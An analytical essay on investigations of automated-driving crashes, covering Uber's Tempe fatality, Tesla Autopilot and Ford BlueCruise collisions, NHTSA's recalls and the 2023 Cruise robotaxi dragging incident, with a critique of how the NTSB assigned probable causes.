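The Volvo came with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever ATG's ADS was engaged. Volvo and ATG told investigators that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brake module couldn't choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, they fixed both problems by changing the frequency of ATG's radars and prioritizing the commands. There is no indication in the NTSB report that these fixes needed new technology, so disabling the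 Volvo system looks like a design gap too.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, assuming ideal sensors and a driver who did nothing. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result. The car was also travelling at 43 to 44 mph when the brakes would have come on, which was at or just above the system's stated upper limit of 43 mph.

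An outside test gives the simulation some support. Thatcham Research in Britain drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially. The NTSB concluded that the Volvo system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which retells the crash partly from the operator's side, goes further, reporting a finding that the system would likely have prevented the crash.

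ATG had also cut the crew of each test car from two employees to one. Until autumn 2017, one employee watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. ATG then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, which let the company run more cars. The NTSB found that the change also removed a second observer and gave the remaining operator more to do, including occasionally looking away from the road to use the tablet.

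The operator in Tempe had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. On the first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and raised her eyes about one second before it.

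She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet, but its logs showed no interaction. In a later account, which *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* repeats, she said Uber had instructed her to monitor a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, and she had believed an automatic braking system was on. Uber said she was supposed to check the channel only when she wasn't driving. The streaming records are evidence against her account of the distraction, but they don't show whether she believed the car would brake automatically. If she did, she had less reason to regard herself as the last safeguard.

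### The wording of the probable cause

The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated driving system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal ...". It listed three contributing factors at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which were inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails). The Board attributed all three to the group's "inadequate safety culture". It listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as further factors.

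The statement omits the changing labels, the lost tracking history, action suppression, Volvo's brakes and the second operator. The Board addressed all of these elsewhere in the report, several in formal findings, and a reader could include them under "risk assessment". But with that wording, the Board faulted ATG for failing to manage the software's weaknesses and didn't name the weaknesses themselves. The Ethiopian investigators did almost the opposite after the second 737 MAX crash, putting the software in the probable cause and leaving out the crew.

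The Board's ordering is defensible. ATG was testing unfinished software that everyone involved expected to make mistakes, and the operator was there to catch them. On this view, the abnormal event was the operator watching television, rather than the software's wrong label. She was trained, investigators found no evidence that she was fatigued, and company policy banned phone use while driving.

There also seems to be good evidence for the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Investigators checked the sight lines and the lighting, and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. They allowed for the curve before the crash site, where a driver would probably have been looking along the bend.

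The first argument against the ordering of causes comes from the NTSB's own account of human attention. The Board wrote that when people have to watch automation for failures, "humans are very poor at this task". It called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and had already found similar inattention in crashes of production cars with partial automation. The human-factors site Visual Expert found the Board's conclusions "highly surprising" for this reason. One operator's failure to monitor the automation doesn't explain much if most people do that task badly.

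ATG also had evidence that its operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking the phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Yet it stopped putting a second person in the car during the same period. It filmed every operator but rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash.

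Other counterfactuals are about as strong as the one about the operator. If Volvo's automatic emergency braking had been on, the car would probably have missed Herzberg or hit her at low speed, even with the same distracted operator. A second employee in the car might have seen Herzberg or told the operator to put the phone away. So the counterfactuals alone don't justify calling the operator's inattention the probable cause and everything else a contributing factor. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety and security, puts the misclassification first in its account of the crash, then adds the disabled braking and the inattentive operator.

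The Board addressed none of its recommendations to operators. In a concurring statement, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and accused both the operator and ATG's management of complacency. Two months earlier, the Board had also criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a failure. The operator's inattention was clearly a cause, but the report's evidence gives little reason to rank it above ATG's decisions.

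### Safety culture as a cause

The NTSB used "safety culture" to mean the values, attitudes and competencies that shape how an organisation manages safety. ATG employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The company rarely enforced its drug-testing policy and never tested this operator, even after the crash.

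The unwatched videos bear directly on the crash, because a safety manager who regularly reviewed them could have seen operators looking at their phones. The drug-testing failures are less relevant, since the NTSB ruled out impairment of the operator as a factor. They show that ATG neglected its own rules, but not that this led to the death. "Inadequate safety culture" is also hard to test as a cause, because it doesn't specify what would have happened differently. The claim is more convincing when investigators break it down into particular decisions, such as not reviewing the videos.

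The courts dealt with blame separately. Federal law bars NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. According to *What's my role?* (2024), a paper that models who was responsible for what in the crash, prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

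### Uber's simulation of the crash with later software

NTSB investigators asked ATG how its technical changes might have affected the crash. ATG simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, using the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions. It reported that the new version would have labelled her as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, and predicted that she would cross. ATG also reported that the car would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her.

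If the result is sound, the crash didn't come from an intrinsic limit, because the same kind of technology could handle the scene six months later. At least two of the changes required no scientific advance. ATG made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians who cross in the middle of a block. Engineers could have made both changes before March 2018, which fits the definition of a design gap. Volvo's system supports the same conclusion independently of Uber's account, since an ordinary production car could already brake for a dummy pushing a bicycle.

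But the simulation can't show which change led to the earlier braking. ATG had changed several things at once, and the NTSB report doesn't mention running the March software in the same simulation for comparison. The new software also labelled Herzberg correctly from early on, so the run may not have tested what happens to an object's history when its label changes. And because the software braked so early, the run doesn't show whether removing action suppression would have been enough.

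The report doesn't make clear whether ATG fed the new software the original sensor recordings or simulated ones. Simulated data might have been cleaner and so easier to classify. ATG also knew exactly which scene the software had to handle, so success there doesn't prove that the software would recognise other people with bicycles, trolleys or wheelchairs. Rerunning a crash with changed software is a common way to look for causes, but here the company under investigation ran the test and reported the result.

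ATG reported that false alarms, the reason for action suppression, didn't increase after it removed the delay. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so we can't infer from this how often the new software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph.

### A CAST analysis of the crash

Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied CAST and seven other methods to the crash for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity. He had only the NTSB's preliminary report and press accounts, and he got some facts wrong, such as describing the street as unlit. His analysis is still a useful example of what CAST adds.

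He drew the control structure from international bodies down to the car and looked for failures at each level. At the top, Volvo had let Uber disable the car's built-in safety system, and there were no international standards for vehicle automation. Governments had no rules for testing automated vehicles, and local planners had built a median that looked like a crossing. Uber had not guarded against operators using phones or engineers disabling the Volvo system. In the car, the automated driving system gave no warning of the pedestrian, and Volvo's automatic braking was off.

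The diagram places the operator's inattention among many other failures but doesn't rank them. It shows the failure of the police to detect and arrest Herzberg for being under the influence of drugs the same way as Uber's disabling of the brakes, so it would be little help to an authority deciding what to fix first. Stanton himself preferred another method, AcciMap, which also charts decisions at each level but uses arrows to show how one influenced another.

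He concluded that the failures were mainly of control, not feedback. The final NTSB report casts doubt on this. ATG's cameras recorded operators' behaviour, but ATG seldom reviewed the footage. Operators also encountered jaywalkers before the crash, but ATG didn't change the software's assumptions in response. In CAST's terms these are failures of feedback, and identifying them may be the most useful addition the method could make to the Board's statement.

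*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* reanalysed the crash using published investigative reports and found a similarly broad range of sources of risk, which it sorts into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural.

### What followed from the recommendations

The Board issued six recommendations, all about how testing is managed. It asked NHTSA to require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads. Submission was voluntary at the time. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate the assessments. It asked Arizona to introduce an application process and an expert group to review applications, and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It asked ATG to finish building a safety management system. In letters sent that December, the NTSB (2019) requested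 replies within 90 days.

ATG had made many of its changes before the report came out. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, and installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also created a separate safety department. Uber sold ATG to Aurora, another self-driving developer, in January 2021, so ATG never reached the 2024 target date it had given the NTSB for completing its safety management system.

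Pennsylvania also acted before the final report, publishing guidance in July 2018 that called for either a second operator or enhanced training in tests above 25 mph. Officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Arizona suspended Uber's testing after the crash, but as of November 2019 it still allowed other developers to test the way Uber had.

Federal action has been slower. BTW Media (2026) reported that both recommendations to NHTSA were still open on 15 July 2026, though NHTSA had ordered companies to report crashes. Those reports can help investigators after a failure, but the Board had wanted developers' safeguards examined before their cars went on the road.

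## Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise: known limits and inattentive drivers

The operator in Tempe was an employee testing unfinished software. Owners of cars with partial automation have much the same job of supervising the system on public roads, usually without training. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise both combine adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, with steering that keeps the car in its lane.

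Since 2016 the NTSB has investigated several crashes in which a Tesla using Autopilot or a Ford using BlueCruise drove at high speed into a truck, a barrier or a stopped car, and neither the driver nor the system braked. The manufacturers already knew that their systems handled such obstacles poorly, so much of the argument has been about who should have guarded against this weakness.

### Why the car doesn't brake

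Radar measures an object's distance and how fast it is approaching, but gives only a rough idea of its shape and height. Stopped cars, road signs, overpasses and bridge abutments all approach at the speed of the driver's own car, so radar alone can't reliably tell them apart. A car that braked for all of them would often brake hard when the road ahead was clear, and the vehicle behind might hit it. Engineers therefore make the software ignore stationary radar echoes or wait until the camera has also recognised a vehicle.

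A truck crossing the road causes a similar problem. Because it is moving sideways, the radar measures almost the same approach speed as for a fixed object. The camera records the flat side of a trailer, but engineers built early systems mainly to recognise vehicles from behind.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026, HIR-26-02) describes how the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E responds to stationary vehicles. Above 65 mph, its cruise control doesn't slow for a stationary vehicle, which Ford defines as one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told investigators that it chose this rule because of false alarms and the danger of sudden braking in traffic. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, works at any speed above 3 mph, but only if the combined radar and camera data reach the highest level on a confidence scale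 from 0 to 5.

BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, its cruise control was designed not to respond to stopped cars, leaving emergency braking as the only system that could stop for them. Ford said it wouldn't expect this generation of emergency braking to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to react at high speed in the dark. The owner's manual warned about unlit vehicles at night but didn't mention the 65 mph threshold.

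The system also has to start braking early. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 62 mph must brake hard from 146 feet away to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle on a dry, level road. At 72 mph, the same calculation gives about 195 feet, or nearly two seconds before impact.

The weakness in responding to stopped vehicles seems to come from a particular generation of sensors and a choice about how many false alarms to accept, rather than from an intrinsic limit. A federal standard that takes effect for most new cars in September 2029 will require them to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least to start braking at up to 90 mph. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, already tests how cruise control responds to stationary vehicles at up to 81 mph. The existence of the standard and the tests doesn't prove that cars can pass them cheaply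 and without false alarms.

### How the car checks on the driver

Since the system will miss some obstacles, its safety depends on whether the driver is watching. The older way to check is to measure torque, the turning force the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. This shows that someone is touching the wheel, but not where they are looking. In the Williston crash of 2016, described below, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

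Newer systems watch the driver with a camera. In the Mach-E, it sits on the steering column, follows the driver's eyes and head, and assigns each glance to a zone such as the windshield, the centre screen or the footwell. Only glances at the windshield count as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for five seconds, the car gives a visual warning, in most cases with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally slows to about 6 mph or stops.

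Ford's system restarted the five-second count whenever it detected a glance at the road, even one lasting 0.2 seconds. To earn a top rating from Euro NCAP, a car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds straight or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the 10-second total.

### Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck turning across a divided highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla said soon afterwards that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. The NTSB put less emphasis on the light and found that Tesla hadn't designed the system to recognise crossing traffic.

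On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane into the paved triangle where an exit ramp splits from the highway. It accelerated because it no longer had a car to follow, and hit the damaged crash cushion of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who died, had been playing a game on his phone.

The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 closely resembled the first. A Model 3 travelling at about 69 mph went under a truck crossing the highway, and the car's driver died. He had switched on Autopilot only about 10 seconds before the crash.

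| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors related to automation |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Truck driver's failure to yield, and car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation | A design that let the driver disengage for long periods and use the system against Tesla's guidance |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Autopilot steering out of the lane "due to system limitations", and driver's distraction and overreliance | Ineffective monitoring of the driver |
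| Delray Beach, 2019 | Truck driver's failure to yield, and car driver's inattention due to overreliance | A design that permitted disengagement; Tesla's failure to restrict the system to suitable conditions; NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify such restrictions |

The Board included the system's performance in the probable cause only for the Mountain View crash, likely because Autopilot started that accident by leaving the lane. In each of the two Florida crashes, a truck driver made the first mistake and Autopilot did nothing.

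"System limitations" is a weak explanation by itself, though. The Board attributed the steering error to the vision software's inability to stay in the correct lane, which nearly restates what happened. We can't tell from this whether different software available in 2018 would have kept the car in its lane, so we don't know if the failure was a design gap or an intrinsic limit.

The Delray Beach statement gives the clearest example of use outside the operational design domain (ODD). Tesla intended Autopilot's steering for highways with entry and exit ramps and no cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The highways in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes both had junctions where trucks could cross. After Williston, the NTSB had asked six manufacturers to make their software enforce such limits. Tesla told the Board that the limits didn't apply to a driver-assistance system,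 because the driver decides where it is suitable. On Tesla's view, using Autopilot on the wrong road was the driver's error. The Board treated it as a deployment problem that Tesla could have prevented by using map data to restrict where Autopilot worked.

The Board had also asked the six manufacturers for a better way to check drivers' attention than steering torque. Ford wasn't among them because it didn't yet sell partial automation. When BlueCruise launched, it had both safeguards the Board had wanted. Hands-free driving worked only on mapped highways, which Ford called Blue Zones, and a camera tracked the driver's eyes.

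### San Antonio: a driver the system rated attentive

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and neither its driver nor its software braked or steered away.

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another motorist had swerved around it shortly before the crash. Investigators never found out why it had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the Texas legal limit for driving.

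The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the centre screen. According to the monitoring system's data, in the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0, and the road for 0.2. He looked away from the road for four of the five seconds, but no single glance was long enough to trigger a warning, and the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence.

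The system had warned the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, more than Euro NCAP's limit of 10. A system built to that standard would probably have warned him more often.

It's less clear that more warnings would have saved the Honda's driver. When the second warning sounded, the Honda was about 880 feet ahead and in open view. The Ford driver had to look at the road to clear the warning, but he didn't register the Honda and went back to the screen. A system that required a two-second look might have given him time to see that the car wasn't moving. The Board had good reason to call Ford's reset rule ineffective, but its evidence doesn't show that a better rule would have prevented this crash.

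The Board named the driver's distraction, "stemming from overreliance" on the automation, as the probable cause. It listed two contributing factors: the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position on the road, possibly due to its driver's impairment. But the evidence about detection was thin, because the module that should have recorded what the radar and camera detected had stored nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power explained the missing data, although the police had filmed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards.

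### Philadelphia: detection 0.4 seconds before impact

The module did record the second crash, which happened eight days later. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Mach-E on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit a Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. According to the police, the Prius had broken down in the left lane and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. Both men died. The Ford was again in hands-free mode and was travelling at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

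| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Combined radar and camera detection | Confidence (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | 71 | Moving vehicle 233 feet ahead, to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 71 | No vehicle | 0 |
| 0.4 | 72 | Stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 | 72 | Stationary vehicle 26 feet ahead | 0 |
| 0 | 72 | Impact; collision warning requested within the last 0.2 seconds | 0 |

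The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The system registered the Elantra only when it was 49 feet away, about a quarter of the distance needed to stop. Even then, its confidence was zero, and emergency braking required a confidence of five.

The camera had reported no threat, so the NTSB concluded that the late detection most likely came from the radar alone. But one of the low-resolution pictures that the module saved, taken a second before impact, shows the Elantra in the lane and what looks like a person beside it. The published data don't show whether the camera software failed to recognise the car or recognised it but classified it as no threat, which an engineer would need to know to fix the fault.

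The Genesis may also have blocked the Ford driver's view of the Elantra until shortly before the crash. Investigators had only two seconds of data, so they couldn't tell when the Genesis had changed lanes.

The monitoring system classified the driver, with high confidence, as watching the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash. But its camera had recorded her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had a test driver sit in the same posture in the same model and look at a phone held in the same place. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sits below the rim of the wheel and can't see what is between the rim and the windshield.

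The NTSB listed alcohol impairment first in this probable cause. It estimated from a hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash that the driver's blood alcohol had been between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal standard of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, which may have worsened her impairment. The Board also listed distraction, likely from the phone, and overreliance on and misuse of the automation. It called these factors "potentially interacting" and didn't try to separate them. Ford's monitoring system is designed to detect distraction but not drunkenness, so even a camera that could see the phone would have addressed only part of the problem.

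In 2021, Congress required the Department of Transportation to issue a rule by November 2024 on technology to detect or stop impaired drivers in all new cars. Such technology might have addressed the remaining problems. NHTSA missed the deadline and expected to finish analysing public comments by November 2026. The Board repeated its recommendation to make such systems compulsory.

### Ford's speed control

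The Mach-E's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed to match. Drivers could use BlueCruise without it, or set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The Board listed Ford's "inadequate integration" of this feature with BlueCruise as a contributing factor in the Philadelphia crash because it permitted excessive speed.

The car didn't record whether the feature was on. The NTSB inferred that it was off, because the camera should have read the 45 mph signs and the feature would then have limited the car to 65 mph. However, the car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, so if the camera missed the signs, the feature would have allowed 75 mph and could have been on. The NTSB considered this unlikely because the signs were clearly visible.

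Either way, the Board's criticism of the 20 mph margin holds. Slowing to 65 mph would have given the driver and the sensors little extra time, but at 45 mph, with no other traffic, the stopped Elantra would have been in view for almost eight seconds instead of five. The car would also have been at a speed where its emergency braking had performed well in tests. The Board concluded that the system would then have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. This counterfactual is stronger than the one about the monitoring camera in San Antonio, because emergency braking doesn't depend on the driver responding to a warning.

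The Board chose contributing factors inconsistently. It found that both crashes were probably beyond the capabilities of Ford's collision-avoidance systems, but it listed the failure to detect a stopped vehicle as a factor only in San Antonio, where the detection data were missing. In Philadelphia it listed speed instead, even though the data showed the detection failure in detail. Naming speed was more useful, since Ford could change the limits in software, but someone who read only the two statements might conclude that the sensors had worked better in Philadelphia.

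### Recording data and setting standards

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when an employee saw the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Its cars sent data to the company, but the data didn't include whether the airbags had gone off. Ford needed a special tool from its supplier to read the monitoring module. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on.

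NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes involving partial automation since 2021. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 and Ford 35. Tesla's cars automatically notify the company of many crashes, and the NTSB found that this probably explains much of the gap, more than any difference in safety does. It also concluded that NHTSA's database likely misses many crashes.

The Board asked NHTSA for three rules covering new cars with partial automation:

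- The car must notify its manufacturer of any crash that NHTSA requires it to report.
- The car must record whether the automation was available and engaged, which alerts the driver received, and any faults.
- The monitoring system must add up short glances away, distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it, and warn sooner.

It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle. It asked Ford to improve its monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and tighten the speed margin. Drivers could switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, though neither driver had. The recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles, not to the Mach-Es already on the road.

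The Board first asked for standard data on automated control systems in 2017, after the Williston crash. It closed those recommendations in 2026, judging the response unacceptable. NHTSA had planned to consider adding such data to its rules for crash recorders, but dropped the plan in 2025. Since July 2022, the European Union has required new models to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

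### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation and recall

NHTSA looked at Autopilot across the whole fleet. It opened an investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit emergency vehicles at the roadside, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022. Its staff reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside about half, for example because the data were insufficient or another driver was at fault, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

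- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. Fourteen people died in these crashes.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering without meaning to.

In 59 of the frontal crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. The figures show that the Williston and Delray Beach crashes weren't isolated cases. They can't be used to compare Autopilot's crash rate with that of human drivers, because NHTSA had no matching count of miles driven.

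When NHTSA closed the analysis in April 2024, it concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for a system as permissive as Autopilot. Drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could deliver. The NTSB had blamed individual drivers for overreliance, but NHTSA treated that overreliance as the predictable result of a safety defect.

Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 (recall 23V-838). Its Part 573 report described the defect as controls that might not be sufficient to prevent drivers from misusing the steering feature. Tesla said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but would carry out the recall to resolve the investigation. A software update made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on the steering feature away from a highway, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. The update did not change how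 the cars detected stopped trucks.

NHTSA opened recall query RQ24-009 as it closed the analysis. It had reports of crashes in cars with the new software and concerns from its own preliminary tests. Part of the remedy also required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. The crashes alone don't prove the recall failed, since even a good remedy wouldn't prevent every crash. The opt-in requirement is stronger evidence, because the drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot are probably the least likely to choose stricter supervision.

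In later investigations, the agency paid more attention to what the systems can detect. It began examining BlueCruise in April 2024, after the two fatal crashes, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in January 2025, covering about 129,000 Mach-Es. It was partly examining how well the system detects stationary vehicles at highway speeds in the dark. In March 2026 it also escalated an investigation into 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can steer through city streets but still needs a watchful driver. According to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*, the agency is concerned that the system may fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it. A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns Teslas that ran red lights or drove into opposing lanes.

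### Who is asked to change

All the parties in the Ford cases could agree that a Mach-E travelling at 72 mph at night couldn't be relied on to brake for a stopped car. If the driver is expected to compensate for this, the crash is a driver error. Ford takes this position in its manual, which makes drivers responsible for watching the road at all times, and Tesla took it in its answer to the Board about where Autopilot may be used. The position is incomplete but accurate, since an attentive driver would probably have avoided the Honda.

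However, the NTSB repeated its point from the Tempe report that people monitor automation poorly, and added that instructions and warnings have limited effect. It also cited a survey of owners of three makes of car with partial automation. Depending on the make, between 12% and 52% of owners were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving. A manufacturer that relies on constant attention therefore has good reason to expect that many customers won't provide it.

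If the manufacturer is expected to restrict the system, the same crash counts as a deployment gap. That label fits the Delray Beach crash well, because the car was on a type of road that Tesla hadn't designed the steering for. It fits the Ford crashes less well, because only the missing supervision matches it. Both cars were on approved roads, in ordinary weather and below the 80 mph cap, so they were within the ODD as Ford had defined it.

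The Ford crashes look more like a design gap. Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 15 mph above the speed at which its cruise control stopped responding to stationary vehicles, and it could have set a lower maximum. A 65 mph maximum might not have been enough, because the sensors detected the Elantra so late. A tighter speed margin in the work zone, together with a monitoring camera that had the phone in view, would have had a better chance.

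According to the NTSB, Ford replied that its balance between missed obstacles and false alarms was consistent with the rest of the industry. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether the balance was acceptable in a car that invited drivers to take their hands off the wheel. The crashes also show that mapped roads and an eye-tracking camera, the two safeguards the Board had wanted after Williston, aren't sufficient. They may still prevent many crashes, but we can't tell from two cases.

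### Katy, Texas: a driver who pressed the accelerator

A more recent Tesla crash shows why investigators need to know more than whether the automation was on. On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had been using self-driving (Fortune, 2026).

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account released on 15 July, confirmed that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised). But data recovered from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

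Tesla had given the same explanation within days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, who wrote that the car had reached 73 mph and that the driver still had the accelerator pressed after the crash. The local outlet Covering Katy described the NTSB's findings as independent corroboration. The findings do corroborate Tesla's account, but both rest on data recorded by the car. Prosecutors had already charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July.

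In San Antonio and Philadelphia, the software kept the cars moving while the drivers did nothing. In Katy, the data indicate that the driver accelerated the car himself, so the crash can be explained without assuming that the software failed to detect the house.

The NTSB's preliminary findings describe the driver's override but name no probable cause. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* went beyond them when it summarised the NTSB as saying that the driver, not the software, had caused the crash. The findings don't explain why he pressed the accelerator, which he may have done deliberately, by mistaking it for the brake, or for some other reason. They also don't address whether the car should have accepted full acceleration on a residential street.

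## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, 2023

In 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

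The NTSB's list of automated-driving investigations doesn't include this crash. The most detailed technical account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of it that January, attached to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with regulators.

### The crash second by second

Exponent used the robotaxi's logs and video, and measured time from the moment the car touched the woman. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, combined Exponent's timelines into one and read the earliest speeds off its graphs.

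| Seconds from impact | Robotaxi speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Woman enters the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane, facing oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
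| −0.3 | – | Software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | 18.6 | Robotaxi hits her and records a side impact |
| 0.23 | – | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | – | Robotaxi starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | – | Her body resists the car's motion, and traction control activates |
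| 5.8 | – | Software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | 0 | Robotaxi comes to rest |

The robotaxi's lidar first detected the woman 38 seconds before the impact, and the software tracked her correctly as she walked through the intersection. When she stepped in front of the car, its machine-learned prediction software forecast that she would be out of the way in time, so the car kept accelerating. She crossed its lane and paused in the Nissan's. By then the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path and did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her.

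After the Nissan hit her, she tumbled over its hood and roof, and the robotaxi began to track her only intermittently. It eventually braked because it detected something in the road ahead. It treated unidentified objects as possible pedestrians, so it didn't need to recognise her to brake. But it had slowed by only half a mile an hour when it hit her.

### Whether the car could have avoided the first impact

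Exponent concluded that the first impact happened because the Nissan threw the woman into the robotaxi's path. It added that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her.

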